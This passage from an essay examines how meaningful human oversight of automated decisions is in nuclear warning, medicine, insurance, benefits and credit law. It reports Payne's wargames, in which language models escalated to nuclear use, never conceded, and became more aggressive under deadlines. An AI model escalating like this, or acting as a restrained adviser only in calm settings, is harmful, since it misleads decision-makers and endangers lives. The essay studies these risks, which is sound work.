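The draft leaves out the ban on nuclear targeting by AI that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Targeting matters because a president with a few minutes to decide can only choose from the options planners have prepared. If software picked the targets, it could determine whether the smallest option killed ten thousand people or a million, and the Senate committee's ban would not apply.

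A critic named González wrote in Responsible Statecraft that it is misleading to suggest Gillibrand's bill would prohibit military AI, since an under secretary of defense could approve uses such as nuclear command and control. He is partly right, because the bill would let a senior official approve AI for early warning after tests and a legal review. The bill also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that need such approval. This is hard to reconcile with its ban on using AI for that purpose, though the ban would presumably prevail.

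### Language models in simulated crises

Some evidence on how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

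Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

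| Model | Games reaching the level of tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The middle column may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it counts every move above a threshold, and some of those moves were threats of larger strikes. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear move, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time.

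GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become dangerously aggressive in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

These results are weak evidence about real leaders. The games involved no real deaths or destruction. The instructions gave the simulated leaders personalities, including a taste for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models were also presumably trained on a lot of strategic theory and fiction, in which crises tend to escalate. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly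 more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Real leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons.

The games are more relevant to the advice a leader might get from a model. A missile warning imposes a deadline, and GPT-5.2 would have looked like a cautious adviser in tests without time pressure. Newer models may behave differently, so a government would have to test the one it planned to use.

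### When only minutes remain

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a signal on a radar screen. That president has full authority, and her decision changes what happens. But she has almost no time, and if all her information comes through one AI system, she can't check it independently, much like an official who sees only a score and a summary.

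Keeping the president in the decision still has some value. No missiles are launched if she hesitates, and she can refuse to act on a warning she distrusts without proving it wrong. That protection is weaker if her advisers tell her she must launch her missiles before an attack destroys them.

Whoever judges a warning of nuclear attack needs a way to check it without relying on the system that displays it. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected any missiles.

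Checking satellite warnings against radar protects against false alarms, but AI could remove that protection. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will give false alarms on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the same software interprets both sets of data and one fault can affect both readings, this could happen about every three years. In either case, the president would see two confirmations.

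AI could also give her more time. Software that recognised reflected sunlight in seconds might have ended Petrov's false alarm before the system reported a second missile. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. As with target lists, the time saved helps only if commanders use it for checking.

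A human who makes the final launch decision is an adequate safeguard only if other people can read the sensors without the AI, and if the country's weapons can survive an attack, so that she has time to wait for those readings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that governments are introducing AI before they have the safety frameworks to manage it, and that every nuclear-armed country should review its systems. Reviewers could feed data showing a false attack into the software during an exercise and measure how long the officers take to realize it is false.

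## Medical decisions

In medicine, waiting for a person to decide can kill, whereas with nuclear weapons it is usually the safer course. A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may die while the hospital finds a doctor to confirm a diagnosis its software has already made. There is also much better evidence about AI in medicine than in missile warning, because researchers can test a system on cases where the right diagnosis later became clear. AI now does better than doctors in many of these tests, so anyone who wants a doctor to decide has to explain why the patient should accept a less accurate answer.

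### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*, and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO works in steps. It simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask the patient, order tests, and revise their theories as results come in. Many tests of medical AI instead provide a neat summary of the case and a choice of answers.

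On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system named the right diagnosis 83% of the time. General physicians with textbooks and the internet were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), because the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Microsoft has since let physicians look things up, which helped them but left them far behind the AI. Physicians without references scored only 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The comparison still included no specialist teams. It would also give no credit to a family doctor who can't name a rare blood disease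 but sends the patient to someone who can, even though she has done her job well.

The simulation also had no real patients; in the 2025 version, a language model supplied facts from the case file on request. Real patients forget which tablets they take, or mention chest pain only as they are leaving. A doctor can also see that a patient is grey and sweating before asking any questions. Each published case was eventually diagnosed, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing that needs treatment. A system that excels at rare diseases might therefore suspect them too often in ordinary patients.

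The study measured diagnosis and could not establish whether anyone would have recovered. Microsoft plans to try the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. Most of the other notable results come from simulations too. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a model working alone stabilised virtual emergency patients. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that two more systems, Mira and Google's Amie, matched or beat doctors in studies in *Nature*, but on simulated patients who communicated only by text.

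However, Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found chatbots consistently worse at listing the possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. Doctors who must act before test results arrive depend on that list. The finding is weak evidence about current systems because the researchers had switched off the models' web search and reasoning.

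### Doctors with and without AI

Hospitals also need to know how doctors perform with AI's help, which two randomised trials from 2025 measured. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage patients described on paper, and gave half of the doctors GPT-4. Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a tool that compared their diagnosis with its own and showed where the two differed. In both trials, the doctors without AI could use ordinary references.

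| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (managing patients, median score) | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett (diagnosis, average score) | 75% | 85% if the AI gave its opinion first, 82% if the clinician did | 90% |

In both trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The gaps between the last two columns could be due to chance, so the trials don't prove that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, but there is also no sign that the doctors improved them.

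In April 2026 Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that a newer OpenAI model had scored 89% on Goh's test. The critic allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme adds points for each of 22 items and deducts none for wrong or unnecessary tests, so an AI that lists everything does well. A real patient given all those tests would face extra blood samples, radiation and false alarms.

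Brodeur's team also made a fairer comparison, using the records of 76 real emergency patients. The hospital had already treated them, so nobody acted on the AI's advice. At triage, when little information was available, the AI was right 67% of the time and two senior doctors 50% to 55%. By admission, after a full set of tests, the difference was no longer significant. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient in whom the AI correctly suspected lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. If the pattern holds, AI helps most in the first hour, when delay does the most damage and doctors have the least information to check its advice against.

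There is less evidence from live care. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on software it had built with OpenAI to check clinicians' notes and warn them of likely mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The clinician makes the decision and the software reviews it, so nobody has to wait for a human check.

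### Breast screening in Sweden

The best trial on real patients tested AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the normal reading or one with AI. The software rated each scan's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the rating, and helped them find suspicious areas.

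In a screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups gave a false alarm to about 1.5% of women without cancer. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce and women wait for results.

In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. The trial is therefore strong evidence for replacing one of the two human readers on most scans. It can't show whether the remaining reader added anything, because no group's scans were read by AI alone.

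Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 if all the extra cancers found with AI would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening. Doctors may have caught some of the extra cancers years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may have been growths that would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does only harm. Longer follow-up should help show how many there were of each.

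### Loss of skill

Some medical evidence now supports Bainbridge's warning that skills fade once a machine takes over. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The software highlights adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% a few months after they had begun using it for other patients.

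That is a fall of about a fifth among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. The result justifies running a trial, but it is too weak to support an exact estimate.

Some loss of skill is harmless. Engineers can no longer use a slide rule, but calculators rarely fail. Losing a skill matters more when a hospital relies on doctors to catch the machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones only 20%. In the review formula, *c* therefore depends heavily on experience that AI may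 prevent the next generation from getting.

A hospital could have its doctors do one procedure in ten without AI and measure how well they do. That would preserve some skill, but the doctors might miss adenomas in those patients that the software would have detected. Having doctors record their findings before they see the software's would be safer for patients, because the software could still flag what the doctors had overlooked.

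### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets some companies' AI prescribe medicines under a programme that suspends certain rules for a trial period. The first, Doctronic's system, has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its treatment plans matched those of physicians 99% of the time. In October the state approved its first AI to issue new prescriptions, a Nolla Health system that prescribes for acne from a short list of skin treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

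Oversight of Nolla loosens in three stages. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar plan for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. That plan has a pass mark for each of the first two stages.

| Stage | Nolla | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 100 | First 250, with agreement above 98% |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th | Next 1,000, with agreement above 99% |
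| A doctor checks a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

In the first stage, a doctor reviews the patient's case before she uses the cream. In later stages, she may have used it before anyone looks at her case, though a doctor who spots a mistake can still tell her to stop.

This is a sensible design, because the company has to justify each reduction in oversight with results from real patients. Whether it is safe depends on those results. As a rule of thumb, *n* prescriptions in a row without a dangerous mistake rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of dangerous mistakes above 3/*n*. That is 3% after 100 prescriptions and 0.6% after 500. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. These numbers of prescriptions may be enough for acne cream, which seldom does lasting harm, but would be far too small for blood thinners.

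Agreement with the AI is also a doubtful test for passing the first step, because doctors may agree out of automation bias. In its guidance *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to compare disagreement between AI and doctors with disagreement among doctors, which can expose this bias. If two doctors working separately would differ over 8% of patients, a reviewer who agrees with the AI 98% of the time is probably deferring to it. Nolla's AI should prescribe without approval only after doctors have written their own prescriptions for the same patients, without seeing the AI's, and have disagreed with it no more often than with each other.

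Reviewers should also weight mistakes by the harm they do. Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250, but four small differences over dose would matter less than one patient whose mania the AI had missed. Reviewers should also look at people whom the AI turned away or reassured, since a check on prescriptions alone would miss the man whose supposed acne was an infection.

Before moving to weekly samples, the company should have to show what happened to its patients, including side effects and whether their skin improved. The samples also have to be large enough to catch mistakes. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong, they will find a mistake in only about one week out of five or six. A company that replaces its model should start again at the first stage, for the same reason that the Pentagon's directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms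 change substantially.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected to Doctronic's pilot. State officials replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) and declined to suspend the pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes their finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". Physicians were still overseeing the renewals then, so the finding is limited evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

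The state has been firmer about who is liable for harm. Its contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. A doctor who checks a weekly sample of prescriptions is therefore less likely to be blamed for the AI's errors in those she never saw.

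*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a permanent law that Utah is drafting for its 2027 session. The draft would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient. By that test, Nolla's later stages involve no meaningful review. The draft would not forbid such systems, but it would stop companies from passing off a weekly sample as a doctor's judgement. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three pilots in October that could end in care without human review, so the question will come up again soon.

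### Ending treatment

A biopsy can usually confirm whether a mammogram has been read correctly, so there is a strong case for having the most accurate reader, human or AI, read the scans. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found, but a screening programme can make that decision once, in public, for all its patients.

Suppose an 80-year-old man is on a ventilator after a severe stroke, and software correctly estimates that he has a 10% chance of living at home again. Some patients would take that chance, while others would rather die now than spend two months in intensive care and probably die there. Somebody still has to judge what the prediction means for this man and authorise the hospital to act on it. That decision belongs to him, or to the people who speak for him if he can't speak for himself, and neither a better model nor a better doctor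 can make it for them.

The strongest objection to relying on families is that they are often wrong about what patients want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Some ethicists have proposed software that would predict those choices from the choices of similar people, or from the patient's own writings. If the software were right 80% of the time, a family that ignored it might put a patient through treatment he would have hated. That is a good reason to show the family the prediction, but a weaker reason to let the software decide. His daughter may know that he wanted to live until a grandchild was born, and a hospital that needs the bed has an interest in what the software decides.

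Predictions of death are also harder to test than readings of scans. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever the software predicts that a patient will die, nearly all those patients will die, partly because of that decision, and the software's record will look accurate even if some of them could have recovered.

### Refusing insurance cover

An insurer deciding whether to refuse an operation has to judge whether it would help the patient, which is a question of medical fact, and how much benefit justifies the cost, which is a question of values. The insurer also saves money by refusing.

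Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not AI, make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances. The law does not require a clinician to approve a request, so an insurer can use software to approve requests immediately and send the doubtful cases to a person.

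It makes sense to require a human check when an insurer's AI refuses a treatment but not when it approves one. A wrong approval usually costs money, while a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, and checking approvals would make everyone wait. Some approved operations do more harm than good, and a refusal might have prevented them, but the patient's doctor has at least already judged that she needs the treatment.

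A clinician can sign off on a decision without giving it meaningful review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the software was not AI and that the reviews concerned payment after treatment. In California, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request would be breaking the law, because she could hardly have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time, and patients cannot see how long anyone spent on their refusals. Regulators could ask insurers how long each reviewer spent per case and how often she overruled the software, then compare both with the share of refusals that independent doctors reverse on appeal.

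## Decisions about liberty, benefits, credit and work

When an insurer refuses an operation, another doctor can re-examine the medical question. Decisions about liberty, benefits, credit and work depend more on rules, and on facts that the person affected may know best. Lawyers therefore have a further argument for keeping people in these decisions, which is that an authority about to take something from someone owes that person reasons, a hearing, and a decision-maker who can make an exception.

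A benefits claimant flagged by software may need to be told why, to be heard, and to have her case decided by an official who can depart from the rules. She won't know what to explain unless the agency tells her that undeclared wages caused the flag, and she can't point out that she did the work a year earlier unless somebody listens. If the rules count wages in the month they arrive, her explanation will help only if an official may depart from them. Whether or not officials make fewer mistakes than software on average, she may know something that is missing from the software's data.

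### Due process for software

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron used failures in American benefits systems to argue that programmers who turn rules into code can change them without following either of the procedures that normally bind an agency. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property. An agency deciding about one person normally has to notify her and hear her side. An agency making a general rule normally has to publish it and invite comments.

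Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law contained. The state took about two years to correct it, although a newspaper had reported the problem. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but hundreds of thousands were still wrong. Citron blames automation bias, but she also reports that workers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors. Some workers evidently saw the mistakes and had no proper way to overrule the software.

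She proposes that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step and of who entered them. In the claimant's case, the trail would show the payroll entry and the rule that treated the date of payment as the date of work. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on the computer. Agencies should also test their software on invented cases before using it, and leave decisions to people where the law lets someone plead unusual circumstances.

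Cost is an obstacle to having the software examined, because American courts weigh the value of an extra procedure against its expense. If an expert charges $20,000 for the examination and the claimant's payments are worth $5,000, the court will probably not require it. Citron argues that courts should also count everyone else affected by the same error. If the faulty rule has stopped payments to 1,000 people, the examination costs $20 per person.

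Automation can also produce reasons that nobody has thought through. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. Otherwise she has to revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. A claimant would get a hearing and a written explanation, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, and agreeing takes much less effort than disagreeing. The referee could avoid much of this by reaching her own decision first and using the software only to write it up.

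### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that these arguments justify a general right to have a person decide. He tests them on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

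Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, and that software designers can build reasons into their programs beforehand. An official may also humiliate a claimant, who might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. By definition, nobody has a right to an exception made out of mercy. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, an explanation based on other facts can't change the answer.

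His main objection is that human review can add errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, and differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal may not help either, because people the software judged correctly will appeal too, and some will persuade the reviewer.

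Whether appeals help depends on who makes them. Suppose the benefits software suspends 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. An official restores payments to 90% of the wrongly suspended people who appeal, and mistakenly restores them to 10% of the correctly suspended people who appeal.

| | Clear letters | Vague letters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended people who appeal | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
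| Rightly suspended people who appeal | 200 of 900 | 400 of 900 |
| Errors the official corrects | 72 | 18 |
| Errors she adds | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions left | 48 | 122 |

The official judges cases equally well in both columns, but her hearings halve the errors in one and increase them in the other. An agency can influence which result it gets through the letters it sends. A wrongly suspended claimant can recognise the mistake if the letter names the payroll entry behind the suspension. If the letter is vague, appeals will come from people with the time, money or nerve to try. Huq expects wealth and education to predict who appeals, which is a good reason to improve the letters before giving up on hearings.

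Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce by requiring better data and testing. If the agency recorded when people did their work, it would stop making the mistake it made in the claimant's case for everyone, which is a better remedy than correcting one file at a time. But somebody has to discover the fault first. Appeals are one way to do that, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose wider problems.

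Huq also concedes that group statistics may be a fair basis for predicting what someone will do but are a weaker basis for blaming them for something they have done. In a fraud case, a score based on how similar claimants behave would be the same whether or not this claimant had hidden a job, while her employer's account of when she worked would probably differ. Huq thinks relying on such statistics mainly harms the state, because punishment deters people less when it doesn't depend on what they did. But the claimant surely has her own interest in the agency having evidence about her conduct when it accuses her of fraud.

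Other scholars have looked for a middle position. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European version of the right has failed, and wants the law to protect people's agency by other means as well. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, answer arguments like Huq's by arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, so proof that human judgement is flawed doesn't settle whether humans should make them.

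A right to contest fits the claimant's case best. It lets her tell someone about the arrears who can restore her payments, without requiring an official to make every first decision. But the agency has to hear her before it stops the money, or soon enough afterwards for her to keep her flat.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

European law already contains a right of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

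- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under each exception, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a use that a law may authorise, so a government could let its benefits agency automate suspensions as long as these safeguards were in place.

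Guidance from European data protection authorities requires human involvement to be meaningful for a decision to fall outside Article 22. Otherwise, an organisation could escape the ban by paying someone to approve results without reviewing them. Huq reports that the guidance exempts decisions in which a person reviews the result and considers other factors, but leaves unclear how to assess the quality of the review.

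Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this explanation, but two years later, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. Private rules that require human review, such as OpenAI's restriction on automating high-stakes decisions without it, can also make it necessary to judge whether the review is more than symbolic.

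The SCHUFA case went further, because the human decision-maker worked for a different organisation. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information company, gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the factors, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to give her an explanation, since it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one, since banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

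By the same reasoning, a suspension signed by an official might still fall under Article 22 if she suspended nearly everyone the software flagged. But the judges didn't define "strongly", and when an agency runs its own software, there is no gap in legal protection between two organisations for a court to close. The agency could also defend the official's review by showing that she had caught planted errors.

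### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people in this position are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the judgment, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

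It may be enough to explain to someone how far different data would have changed the result, but sending them a mathematical formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough. The benefits agency could tell the claimant that the software would not have flagged her if the payroll record had dated the work to the previous year. She would then know which fact to prove. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

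### Britain's 2025 change

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which makes it harder to defend a token signature as human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

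The Act also makes it easier for organisations to use fully automated decisions. For most such decisions, they no longer need one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. So the law defines human involvement more carefully but requires it less often before a decision takes effect. This may work well for a refused phone contract, but a claimant who needs money for rent would gain little from human intervention that comes long after the rent is due.

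The European Commission proposed a smaller relaxation in November 2025. It would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with the design of the system as well as the use of its output. Its high-risk category covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, most credit scoring, and AI for hiring, promoting and dismissing workers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

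- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an official whose manager counts her refusals to follow the software. An agency could perhaps comply by appointing someone who is able to override the software but never does. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, even if a person made the final choice.

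The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If two officers each reject half of the false matches and 5% of the true ones, and their errors are independent, together they will reject 75% of the false matches and nearly 10% of the true ones. But both officers see the same blurred picture, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes. EU or national law can also waive the check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users, if it considers the check disproportionate.

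The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

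### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made roughly the same mistake that threatens the benefits claimant. The welfare agency took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency presumed it had overpaid them.

Suppose a man earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. He correctly reported no income while claiming. His yearly income was A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that he had failed to report A$800 in every fortnight of unemployment. He would then have to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

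The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". The AI Act might not have covered the scheme because it used simple arithmetic. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

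Staff had previously looked into discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work and sent out more letters than staff could have managed by hand. Some human judgement remained. In 2014, government lawyers advised that this averaging did not fit the law, which required income for each fortnight. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method in several people's cases. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other people with the same problem could not use them. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

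Carney had information, time, competence and authority over the case in front of him. His rulings cancelled individual debts but had no effect on the software that produced them. Citron's audit trail would have shown the averaging, but the people in charge already knew about it. A duty to suspend an automated rule once a tribunal had found it unlawful would have helped more.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

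In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated at least 26,000 parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used software to score the risk that an application was wrong, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official received no information about why the software had given a high score, and so could not tell what had made an application suspicious.

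Better information would have solved only part of the problem. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A mother who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution could have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside.

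A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, lawmakers, officials and judges. Thousands of parents dealt with human officials and a human court, but could not find anyone willing to make an exception. Their experience supports Huq's doubt that human decision-makers are kinder than machines. It also weakens his claim that extra facts don't matter under a closed rule, because judges eventually decided that the same law allowed proportionate repayment.

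### Risk scores in sentencing and bail

Courts seem to offer the protections that these parents lacked, since a judge hears the defendant and can depart from a recommendation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether using COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool with a secret method, at sentencing undermined those protections. Loomis objected that he could not see how the software weighed its factors, and that his score relied on data about groups. His expert witness said that the court did not know which population the software had compared him with.

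The court answered that COMPAS used only public records and information from Loomis, so he could check and dispute the inputs. The EU's Court of Justice required much more of Dun & Bradstreet. Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth, but he could not learn whether a different age would have changed his score. The Wisconsin court held, however, that the score must not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. It also required written warnings to judges about the software's limits, an approach that Green criticises as reassurance without evidence.

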